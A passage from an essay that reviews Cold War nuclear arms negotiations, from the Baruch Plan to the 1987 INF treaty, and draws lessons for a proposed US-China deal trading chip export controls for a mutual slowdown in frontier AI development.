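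In February 1947 Gromyko was still arguing about the order of steps. At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), he complained that eight months had been lost because the Americans made a ban wait for their control system. He wanted to sign the ban first and work out controls afterward. He also called a lasting atomic monopoly "an illusion." In the autumn of 1948 the Soviets shifted further and proposed that a ban and a control treaty take effect at the same time. Western governments refused, mainly because Moscow would accept only periodic inspections of plants that each government continued to own, so simultaneous steps would have solved only part of the problem.

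### What both sides were building

Both governments continued their weapons work while they negotiated. On July 1, 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded a bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, followed by another underwater on July 25. It invited observers from the countries on the UN Commission, including the Soviet Union. The navy wanted to learn how well ships would survive an atomic attack, and historians disagree about whether Washington also meant to intimidate Moscow. *Pravda* took the tests as evidence that America wasn't serious about disarmament.

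On August 1, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which imposed strict secrecy rules. Many scientists who favored international control spent much of 1946 in the fight over the act, campaigning for civilian rather than military management of American atomic energy. This left them less time to examine the plans before the UN.

The American stockpile was much smaller than the public imagined. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Disclosing these numbers would have been risky because Stalin would have learned how little the United States could yet do with its monopoly in a war. Baruch's refusal to reveal much before ratification protected that secret too.

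In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Soviet scientists started their first experimental reactor in Moscow on December 25, 1946, five days before the Commission's vote. They tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, which surprised most American planners. Three months later, delegates to the UN General Assembly were still arguing over whether a ban could come before a system to enforce it.

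Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The military writer George Eliot proposed in 1949 that Washington order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the government never tried this because the public was tired of war, planners didn't know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

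### A bad offer, a settled decision or the monopoly

The gentler plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal report would probably have failed too, though it would have been harder for the Soviets to call it a trick. Wallace's criticism suggests that better terms might have worked. Baruch's threats made his plan easy to attack, and the survey asked Moscow to reveal a great deal for little in return. But the Acheson–Lilienthal report also left the bombs until last, the point on which *Pravda* concentrated. Its Authority would also have owned mines and plants inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow was still rejecting in 1948.

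The evidence that Stalin had already made up his mind is stronger. His crash program was ten months old when Baruch spoke. Historians of Soviet policy whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think he was unlikely to accept any international control, partly because he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Holloway doesn't read the November concession on inspection as proof that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or desirable. The concession also helped the Soviet Union look reasonable while denying the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Gromyko had defended the policy and was recalling it decades later, but his account agrees with the cables and the construction program.

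The American monopoly helps explain why Stalin's decision was firm and why Washington didn't try harder to change it. Many American officials saw no need to hurry. General Groves of the Manhattan Project compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. A war plan called Pincher assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The bomb also seemed to make up for the American troops who had gone home. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, Washington refused to surrender its deterrent without adequate controls because it thought Soviet troops threatened Europe.

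For the Soviet Union, a freeze would have been dangerous even if the Americans had kept their word for a while. If the Soviets had stopped work at the end of 1946 and the agreement had collapsed two years later, they would have restarted with one experimental reactor and might have tested a bomb in 1951 instead of 1949. The Americans could have rebuilt their destroyed bombs much sooner, because their engineers would still have known how to make them.

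The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have partly remedied this by having the Authority build plants around the world. Baruch told the Commission that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months. A plant on Soviet soil would therefore have made it much safer for Moscow to stop its own program. It would also have given Stalin a shortcut to a bomb if he decided to cheat, so American leaders had good reason to build it late.

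Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined," meaning several causes would each have been enough. They doubt that better-informed or more skillful policymaking would have saved it. They list conditions that might have changed the result, including less conflict over Europe and Asia, a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, and equal strength in both nuclear and conventional weapons, which would have made it easier to find a symmetrical deal. The two powers signed arms treaties later, when the balance was closer.

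### The limits of the comparison

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, while Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of an international authority for AI. Citing the spying on the Manhattan Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI secrets would leak even under security as strict as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

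The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, the largest lead possible, yet it offered to give up its own bombs only at the end of the process. This counts against the expectation that a leader's offer becomes more generous as its lead grows. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had of agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda. An American government far ahead in AI might be just as slow to offer concessions that a president couldn't reverse.

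The Baruch Plan is a much weaker test of Aschenbrenner's claim that China would accept a deal once it knew it couldn't win. Stalin expected to catch up, and he was right. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that in September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. The first Soviet test came a little over four years after the first American one. If Stalin had thought catching up would take 30 years, he might have taken Baruch's offer more seriously. But the destruction of two cities hadn't persuaded him that he was beaten, and a lead in AI would probably be harder to demonstrate.

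Starting late also hurt the Soviet Union less than it might hurt a country that fell behind in AI. Once a state can answer a nuclear attack in kind, more bombs add little to its security, so a country that gets the bomb second still gains most of the benefit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful. If an AI lead kept growing, the country behind would have more reason both to bargain early and to attack. The Soviet Union's large army let it wait in reasonable safety while it built a bomb. China already has nuclear weapons, so its leaders could also feel safe refusing an offer unless they believed that American AI would soon make those weapons useless.

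## The 1963 test ban and SALT I, agreements under superiority and parity

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in 1963 it agreed with the United States and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air. In 1968 the same three governments sponsored a treaty to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles and missile defenses for the first time. Between 1963 and 1972, the United States went from six times as many long-range missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union to slightly fewer. The agreements are a rough test of whether rivals make deals while one of them is far ahead or only once they are about even.

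### Three agreements and three balances

A launcher is a missile silo, a submarine's missile tube or a bomber, and one launcher may carry several warheads. The first two rows of the table count strategic weapons, which can reach the other country's homeland, using estimates from Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1988). The third row adds shorter-range weapons. Its American totals are official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and its Soviet totals are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table that the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reposted.

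| | Test ban, 1963 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic launchers, US / Soviet | 1,812 / 302 | 2,191 / 1,206 | 2,167 / 2,207 |
| Strategic warheads, US / Soviet | 3,612 / 589 | 4,839 / 1,605 | 7,601 / 2,573 |
| All warheads, US / Soviet | 28,133 / 4,238 | 29,561 / 9,399 | 26,516 / 14,478 |
| Limits | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | No nuclear weapons for members that did not already have them | A five-year cap on missile launchers; two missile-defense sites each |
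| Checks | Each country's own sensors, no inspections | International inspectors, but only in countries without nuclear weapons | Satellites and other national monitoring, which neither side may obstruct |

In 1963 the United States led the Soviet Union by at least six to one in strategic launchers, strategic warheads and total warheads. By 1972 it was slightly behind in strategic launchers, but it had almost three times as many strategic warheads and nearly twice as many warheads in total. Its lead in strategic warheads hardly changed after 1968, even though the Soviets added about a thousand launchers, because the Americans had begun putting several warheads on each missile.

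These numbers are estimates, because analysts had to guess how many bombs each plane would carry and relied on American intelligence for nearly everything they knew about Soviet forces. Norris and Cochran (1997), in an update of the same tables, moved the Soviet warhead estimates up or down by as much as a hundred. The Pentagon's public figures were lower for both countries, at 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet strategic warheads in mid-1972. None of these differences changes which country had more warheads, but measuring explosive power instead can change which was ahead. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the total explosive power of American weapons fell steadily from the mid-1960s, and the Soviet total was considerably higher in the later Cold War.

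### A test ban at six to one

The negotiators had first tried to ban all nuclear tests. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes to distant instruments, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, while Moscow offered two or three. The treaty they signed in August did not ban underground tests. It needed no inspections because open-air explosions scatter radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can detect from far away.

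The test ban looks like a good precedent for negotiating from a large lead, and American officials described it that way. But Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had good reason to present it as a result of strength, because he was reassuring people who feared that the treaty would weaken America. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that he privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the ban had been possible only because the West had grown stronger. He told the Senate that it could widen the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground.

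The test ban was also acceptable to the weaker side. Baruch's 1946 plan would have stopped the Soviet program before it had produced a bomb, but the test ban put no limit on missiles or warheads. The Soviet Union had 80 intercontinental missiles at the end of 1963 and 909 five years later.

It isn't clear that the American lead was large enough for the United States to dictate terms. By the time of the treaty, Kennedy had realized that even a surprise attack on the Soviet Union would not meaningfully reduce the damage the Soviets could do in return. If rough parity means that neither side can impose its terms, the two countries may have reached it despite a sixfold gap in numbers. Yet in November 1962 Kennedy had told Adenauer that the United States got its way in the Cuban missile crisis because its conventional and nuclear forces were superior, though he too was talking to a nervous ally.

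The treaty also dealt with the possibility that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, a problem that had little to do with the balance between the superpowers. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that Soviet threats over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 came largely from fear of this. A ban on open-air testing makes it much harder for a country to develop its first bomb. American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. The United States also agreed to keep a large force in Germany more or less permanently.

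### Keeping the bomb from other countries

China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, even though the CIA thought the country was barely able to feed itself. McNamara had estimated that seven countries besides West Germany might soon get nuclear weapons, including India, Israel, Japan and Sweden. An American government committee worried that if poorer countries built them, it would be unrealistic to expect Germany and other European countries not to follow. The Soviet Union had similar fears, since a state with its own bomb could also resist pressure from Moscow more easily.

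The main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty was nuclear sharing within NATO. The United States had proposed a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several allied countries, which would have given West Germans a role in nuclear operations. In late 1966, after more Chinese nuclear tests and signs that India might be next, both sides compromised. Washington quietly dropped the fleet proposal and gave West Germany a permanent seat in a group that consulted on NATO's nuclear plans. Moscow stopped pushing for treaty language that would have ended the training of allied crews to deliver American bombs in wartime.

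The Non-Proliferation Treaty required very little of the superpowers. It committed them to pursue disarmament but set no specific cuts. Its inspectors went to countries without nuclear weapons, so neither Washington nor Moscow had to reveal military secrets to the other.

Coe and Vaynman, whose account of transparency and security explains why most arms deals fail, explain this success in an earlier paper, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They compare the superpowers to a cartel. In their theory, the superpowers had seen the spread of weapons disrupt their alliances, so they worked together to coerce the countries that resisted. This was feasible only because most countries joined voluntarily in return for a bargain that suited them. Coe and Vaynman found support for the theory in records of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

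The cartel had limits. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign, and France and China stayed out for decades. The promise of help with civilian nuclear technology also mattered less than Aschenbrenner assumes, because governments could often get that help without signing. Cameron cites research by Dane Swango showing that members could still work on civilian projects with countries outside the treaty, and that Washington was reluctant to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil.

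### SALT I and two ways of being ahead

In the mid-1960s, President Johnson and McNamara proposed limits on missile defenses, and the Soviets turned them down. The Soviet Union had 225 intercontinental missiles at the end of 1965, against 854 American ones. By 1968 the gap had nearly closed, and the Soviets agreed to negotiate. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 under Richard Nixon, who observed that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and now wanted to talk. This is the best evidence that parity mattered, because the side that was behind rejected limits until it had nearly caught up.

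The two governments signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited missile defenses. A five-year Interim Agreement froze missile launchers on land and at sea. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 2,358 launchers, 38 percent more than the 1,710 it allowed the United States.

But the agreement left out bombers and didn't limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had 457 bombers and the Soviet Union 157, and the American planes carried almost half of their country's strategic warheads. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had hoped for a deal that preserved "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best," and the omissions let him claim some of both. Senator Henry Jackson concluded from the launcher numbers that Nixon had given away too much. Congress responded by asking that any future treaty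 not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

The AI balance is just as hard to sum up in one number, since America leads China by much more in chips than in models. Beijing might insist, as Moscow did, on limits based on the measure where it is nearly even, while Washington might prefer limits that leave out its strongest areas.

### Safeguard, a racing step that became a concession

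In March 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a network of a dozen sites that would shoot down incoming missiles. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American skill in electronics and computing would eventually produce a defense far better than anything the Soviets could build. Many senators thought the system cost too much and wouldn't work, and the backlash against the Vietnam War had made them suspicious of new weapons. In August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

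Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows how this narrow escape changed the American position. Laird and Packard realized that Congress probably wouldn't pay for all 12 sites, so they wanted a treaty that would limit the Soviets to two, the number Congress had approved. State Department officials, who considered any missile defense dangerous, also wanted strict limits. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each country, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately.

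When it looked as if Congress might pay for more defenses after all, Laird's Pentagon changed its mind and asked for four American sites for every Soviet one. The American negotiators spent most of a year on this and fell back to two for one, but the Soviets insisted on equal numbers. The Pentagon next wanted to put thousands of small interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets kept only the single site around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger thought Moscow would never accept that. The treaty gave each side two sites, which the two countries later cut to one each.

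Safeguard thus helped produce an agreement that its designers had not intended. Moscow wanted a treaty on defenses alone, but Nixon insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, and in May 1971 the Soviets agreed to link them. Nixon could bargain with Safeguard because the Soviets took American missile defense seriously. He also had little to lose by giving it up, since the sites were unfinished and Congress might have stopped paying for them. The United States completed one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

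The Soviets might still have accepted limits without Safeguard. They had their own reasons to avoid an expensive contest in electronics, and Maurer calls the evidence about their motives limited and mixed.

### Multiple warheads, a racing step nobody traded

The other new American weapon, a missile carrying several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target, had the opposite effect. The United States built these multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) partly to overwhelm a Soviet missile defense. The first missiles carrying them went on alert in August 1970, during the talks. The ABM Treaty later capped Soviet defenses and mostly removed that reason, but deployment continued.

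Both governments offered to limit MIRVs on terms that would have protected their own positions. In 1970 the Americans, who had already tested theirs, proposed banning further tests and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets hadn't tested any yet, so they proposed a ban on production and deployment that left them free to test. The two sides didn't agree, so SALT I didn't limit the number of warheads on a missile.

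The Soviets caught up within a few years. According to Norris and colleagues, Soviet strategic launchers rose only from 2,207 to 2,535 between 1972 and 1987, while Soviet strategic warheads rose from 2,573 to 10,442. The number of American launchers fell slightly over the same period, and American warheads rose from 7,601 to 13,002. Limits on launchers had little effect on the number of warheads.

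MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to fire all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 silos, and would have none left. With three warheads per missile, it could target all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Submarines reduce this danger because they are hard to find, but American planners still worried about their silos.

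Soviet missiles were large and could carry many warheads. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) writes that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. Norris and colleagues later put the 1985 figure at 6,420. Podvig notes that the United States kept its lead in total strategic warheads and had forces more likely to survive an attack, yet Americans increasingly believed that the balance was moving against them. This fear gave opponents of SALT II, the next treaty, one of their main arguments. Because the warheads on a missile were hidden from view, SALT II counted each missile as carrying as many as its owner had tested on it. The Senate never ratified the treaty.

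*The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, a Wilson Center working paper, concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizable buildup. Some of the buildup would have happened anyway, because the United States was already installing MIRVs two years before it signed. Cameron is more sympathetic to Nixon, arguing that he needed some arms racing to keep the coalition for restraint together. On this account, new weapons won over the Pentagon and conservative voters who would otherwise have opposed the agreements, and reassured allies who might have built their own bombs if they had doubted American protection.

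A ceiling on AI chips could fail as the ceiling on launchers did, because better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models. That is why MIRI's draft would also ban some research. A ban on MIRV tests would have been easy to monitor in 1970 because each side could track the other's test flights from a distance, but nobody can observe improvements to algorithms that way.

### Cuba, satellites and the cost of weapons

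Besides parity, another possible reason for these agreements is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which explains the timing of the test ban much better than any change in the numbers of weapons. Cameron thinks the crisis persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that confrontation had gone as far as it could. Moscow and Washington also set up a hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the ban. But the scare faded as both publics came to believe that the two arsenals balanced each other, so the crisis doesn't explain why the superpowers limited their missiles ten years later.

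Satellites were essential to SALT I. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and analysts could use the pictures to count silos and submarines under construction and to spot the large radars that a missile defense needs. Without satellites, a freeze on launchers would have required inspectors, whom the Soviets had refused since 1946. But good monitoring wasn't enough by itself, since the United States had satellites throughout the 1960s while the Soviets were declining to talk.

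The satellites also influenced what the negotiators chose to limit. Washington and Moscow reached parity in what the satellites could photograph, such as silos, while competing in what they couldn't, such as the number of warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

The cost of weapons is difficult to separate from parity because cost helped bring parity about. Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programs, and he wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defenses. The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, while the Soviets kept building. If Americans had been willing to pay for another thousand missiles, the Soviets might not have caught up by 1972, and the talks might have begun later or not at all.

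In 1963, 1968 and 1972 alike, each superpower expected a nuclear war to bring terrible retaliation, whichever had more weapons. That was not true in 1946, when only one side had the bomb. Fear of retaliation could explain why the superpowers wanted agreements at all, while near-equality in launchers explains why they could agree on a ceiling. With so few cases, this reading is plausible but not proven.

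### Parity, advantage or collusion

The economist Thomas Schelling and other arms control theorists saw SALT I as a nearly ideal agreement for two equal powers. Because the two sides had roughly equal missile forces and almost no defenses, neither could hope to disarm the other or escape retaliation. By 1985 Schelling thought that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers and ignored improvements in accuracy and speed. His complaint also applies to SALT I, which did not limit MIRVs.

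Maurer thinks many American officials never wanted stability. His 2022 book *Competitive Arms Control* argues that a central aim of the SALT talks was to steer the competition toward areas where America was stronger. Some terms of the ABM Treaty fit this argument. The treaty allowed research on new kinds of missile defense and limited testing of existing ones, which made Soviet cheating harder to detect. It also let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that Pentagon and White House officials insisted on over the objections of the Soviets and some American negotiators. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw under that clause.

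Those officials and the people who considered missile defense inherently dangerous could support the same text because they cared about different periods. Supporters of stability got strict limits immediately and expected them to last. The Pentagon expected a treaty to hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics improved. Those improvements came 30 years later, long after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

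Brendan Green goes further in *The Revolution That Failed*, arguing that American leaders kept looking for a nuclear edge because they believed it gave them political influence. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association asks why, if the nuclear balance was such a useful bargaining tool, the book leaves out Nixon's attempt to use it. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, but the alert produced little. Green could answer that influence is more often gradual than sudden, but that would make his claim harder to test.

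Maurer's evidence is stronger on what American officials wanted than on what they got. The Pentagon asked for a four-to-one advantage in defenses and received equality. Its real gain was remaining free to deploy MIRVs, which was an advantage only until the Soviets had their own. Coe and Vaynman's theory of collusion explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty well and part of the test ban, but the superpowers had no third party to collude against when they capped each other's missiles. Each theory fits the agreement that its supporters discuss most. Parity is the most convincing explanation for a limit on the rivals' own arsenals, provided that it is measured in launchers.

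These cases offer little support for the idea that a country should build up its strength before it negotiates. Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, examined that policy in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962), a study of how Western governments dealt with Moscow in the years after 1950. She found that Western leaders kept saying it was too early to talk while they were rearming, and that by the time they had rearmed, the Soviets were stronger too.

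Nixon signed SALT I without waiting for such a moment because he expected the United States to get a worse deal later. The Soviets were still adding missiles, and Congress was reluctant to pay for new American ones. He signed even though he privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the agreement.

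## NATO's 1979 missile decision and a 2026 proposal for an AI deal

In December 1979 NATO announced in a single statement that it would put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe and that the United States would seek talks that might make them unnecessary. Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983 when the missiles began to arrive, but in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated all missiles of that type. In October 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed a comparable exchange for AI. The United States would use its chip controls as pressure and give them up once China agreed to a mutual slowdown.

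### Missiles and an offer on the same day

SALT I left out Soviet missiles that could hit Bonn or Paris but not Washington. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old ones with the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads. NATO (1979) worried about the SS-20 partly because the Soviets had reached parity in intercontinental weapons. European governments had begun to doubt that an American president would risk American cities to defend European ones.

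The plan called for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could hit the western Soviet Union within minutes, and 464 slower cruise missiles. NATO would also withdraw 1,000 older American warheads, so the total number of American warheads in Europe would fall. The ministers called the commitment to deploy "the foundation for the pursuit of serious negotiations," and they wanted any limits to be equal and verifiable.

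The ministers were vaguer about what would cancel the missiles, promising only to reexamine NATO's needs in light of what the talks achieved. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), a later summary, describes the arms control effort as meant "to obviate the need for such deployments." According to German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979), deployment would begin in 1983 unless the Soviets had stopped deploying SS-20s by then. These differences mattered in 1982, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced a freeze on SS-20s in the European part of the Soviet Union. Washington dismissed it as a way to lock in a Soviet advantage.

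### The walkout and the treaty

Formal talks opened in Geneva on November 30, 1981. Ronald Reagan had just offered to cancel all the new missiles if the Soviets scrapped their SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Moscow would have given up hundreds of working missiles in return for missiles NATO hadn't yet deployed, much as Nixon had bargained with the unfinished Safeguard system. The Soviets also objected that the Americans wouldn't count British and French nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *NATO Double-Track Decision*.

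In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a private compromise during a walk in the mountains. Each country would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet missiles would carry 225 warheads and the American missiles would carry 300, but the Americans would give up the Pershing II and use only cruise missiles. Both governments rejected it.

On November 22, 1983, West Germany's parliament approved deployment, and the Soviets left the talks the next day. They also suspended negotiations on strategic weapons and announced new missiles for East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't resume talks until March 1985. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a deal on the European missiles, but Gorbachev wanted it to limit American missile defense research too. He dropped that condition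 in February 1987, and they signed the treaty on December 8, nearly eight years after NATO's decision.

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846, with each country's inspectors checking the other's work.

### How much the missiles achieved

*NATO's double-track decision*, published by ENRS, a European network devoted to 20th-century history, gives most of the credit to the pressure. It argues that the Soviet leadership could neither give up its missiles nor keep up in a technological race, so NATO's decision began the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower. This explanation is too simple, because the Soviet leadership did give up its missiles.

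The best evidence that deployment influenced the Soviets is that they refused Reagan's terms while the missiles were only planned and accepted similar terms once they were in place. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev came to power, Moscow also agreed to return to the talks, so his leadership can't explain that decision. But the Soviets had another reason to return, which was to stop the missile defense program Reagan had announced in 1983.

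Gorbachev's leadership explains the treaty's terms. He let British and French weapons stay out of the treaty, admitted American inspectors and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. His predecessors had responded to the same American missiles with more of their own. The weak Soviet economy gave him good reason to want calmer relations, but it can't have been the main reason for this treaty, because the Soviets had already paid for the missiles.

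Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn and The Hague in the autumn of 1983, but they didn't stop the deployment. Public opposition had more influence on NATO's offer, because West German and Dutch leaders needed a serious attempt at arms control before they could persuade their voters to accept new weapons. Public opposition also gave Moscow a reason to wait, since the protesters might get the missiles canceled without any Soviet concessions.

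NATO probably couldn't have gotten this treaty without deploying missiles, since it had no comparable ones to give up. But deployment alone led to no talks for 16 months, and then brought the Soviets back to negotiations without producing an agreement.

Those months followed a dangerous autumn. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Weeks later a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. The new missiles didn't cause these incidents, but they would have left an officer like Petrov less time to decide.

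### Chip controls in exchange for a slowdown

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is a response to calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow frontier AI development. Opponents of a slowdown often say that China would take advantage of it, so Goldstein and Salib argue that any plan for pacing must include a deal that China might accept. They propose that the United States end "throttling", their term for its policy of holding China back by limiting its access to chips, in exchange for an agreement that both countries slow down.

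They don't think China will accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Their earlier essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), described how participants in the AI race believe that the winner will "rule the world." A government that believes this would see a deal that preserved America's lead as a slow surrender. The 2026 essay applies the same reasoning to Washington, which is also unlikely to let its rival take a large lead. They conclude that a safety agreement would probably mean accepting rough parity, in a passage that the newsletter Dog Shirt Daily reprints in *Yeah, No*. They admit that without throttling China could catch up quickly or even take the lead, and they expect strong resistance to the idea.

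Goldstein and Salib used to rely much less on pressure. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) argued that international collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress, and a month later they proposed that the two countries jointly back a single lab. In 2026 they want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to an agreement. The restrictions would continue as long as China refused, and would end in exchange for a commitment from both countries to slow down.

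In the short run this proposal looks much like Anthropic's plan, since both need effective chip controls. They diverge once China is ready to make a deal. Anthropic wants the American lead to keep growing, while Goldstein and Salib would let it disappear. Suppose American models are six months ahead and the agreement limits the United States to half its previous speed. If China could get enough chips to continue at full speed, it would catch up in a year. Supporters of a lasting lead would have to accept that outcome just as the controls they had fought for seemed to be working.

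In 1987, some of Reagan's allies faced a similar choice over whether to support giving up the missiles. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, warned against it, as did NATO's military commander, Bernard Rogers. But Reagan's reputation for being tough on Moscow helped the treaty pass the Senate by 93 votes to 5. Similarly, a president who had spent years tightening chip controls might be better placed to trade them away than one who had always disliked them.

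### What the AI offer would need

NATO announced its plan to deploy missiles together with its offer to negotiate, nearly four years before the first missiles arrived. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 without saying what China could do to have the restrictions lifted. Goldstein and Salib would add such a condition to a policy already in force, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that the policy's real purpose was always to keep China behind.

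Washington could copy the 1979 sequence more closely by announcing future restrictions along with the commitments that would cancel them. It missed a chance to do this in November, when it limited the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes that rule as an attempt to calm public anger over Nvidia's chip sales and an alleged Chinese spy's ties to the company. Its drafters also tried not to antagonize Beijing too much before the Shenzhen summit. A rule written for those reasons gives Chinese leaders little idea of what would get it repealed.

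Missiles were easy to count and destroy, and in 1987 each side gave up the same kind of weapon. Washington's side of an AI trade would be almost as easy to measure, because officials can count licenses and chips. The mutual slowdown would be harder to check, so negotiators would need to define it in terms inspectors can observe, such as the limits on training runs in MIRI's draft.

The steps should also be reversible. NATO could deploy missiles gradually and withdraw them if the Soviets agreed to terms. The United States can restore a licensing rule, but it can't retrieve chips it has already sold or erase what Chinese labs learn from them. Renting chips instead of selling them, as Chung suggests, would be easier to undo. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests selling China a capped number of chips about as good as its own, to keep a fixed American advantage in computing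 power. That would leave China in second place, but negotiators could raise the cap each time inspectors confirmed that both countries were keeping to the slowdown.

China would have to believe both the threat and the promise. The threat lost credibility in 2025, when Washington reportedly paused new export restrictions to help its trade talks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump freeze on export restrictions to China*. That August the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, as Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction*. China promised nothing about AI in return. CEPA's *US Chips and China* finds that Washington's moves in early 2026 didn't make clear whether it wanted to constrain China or sell to it. Beijing might reasonably expect the controls to loosen again without a deal if it waits. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally)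 Takes a Stand* raises the possibility that Xi will respond to the November rule by betting on this.

The promise also has problems. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that his side had taken national security export controls "off the table," according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Even if a president reopened them to negotiation, Congress might not cooperate. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would give each chamber 30 days to review a chip license and possibly block it. Chinese negotiators would want to know whether the next Congress would block a license that a president had promised.

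Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, presents dealmaking and strict enforcement as alternative directions for American policy, and a middle path as more likely than either. Goldstein and Salib's proposal requires both enforcement and dealmaking, in that order.

NATO's approach also took eight years. If a similar process began in October 2026 and took as long, it would end in late 2034, about four years after Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence. A gap as long as the 16 months without talks after the 1983 walkout might by itself use up most of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

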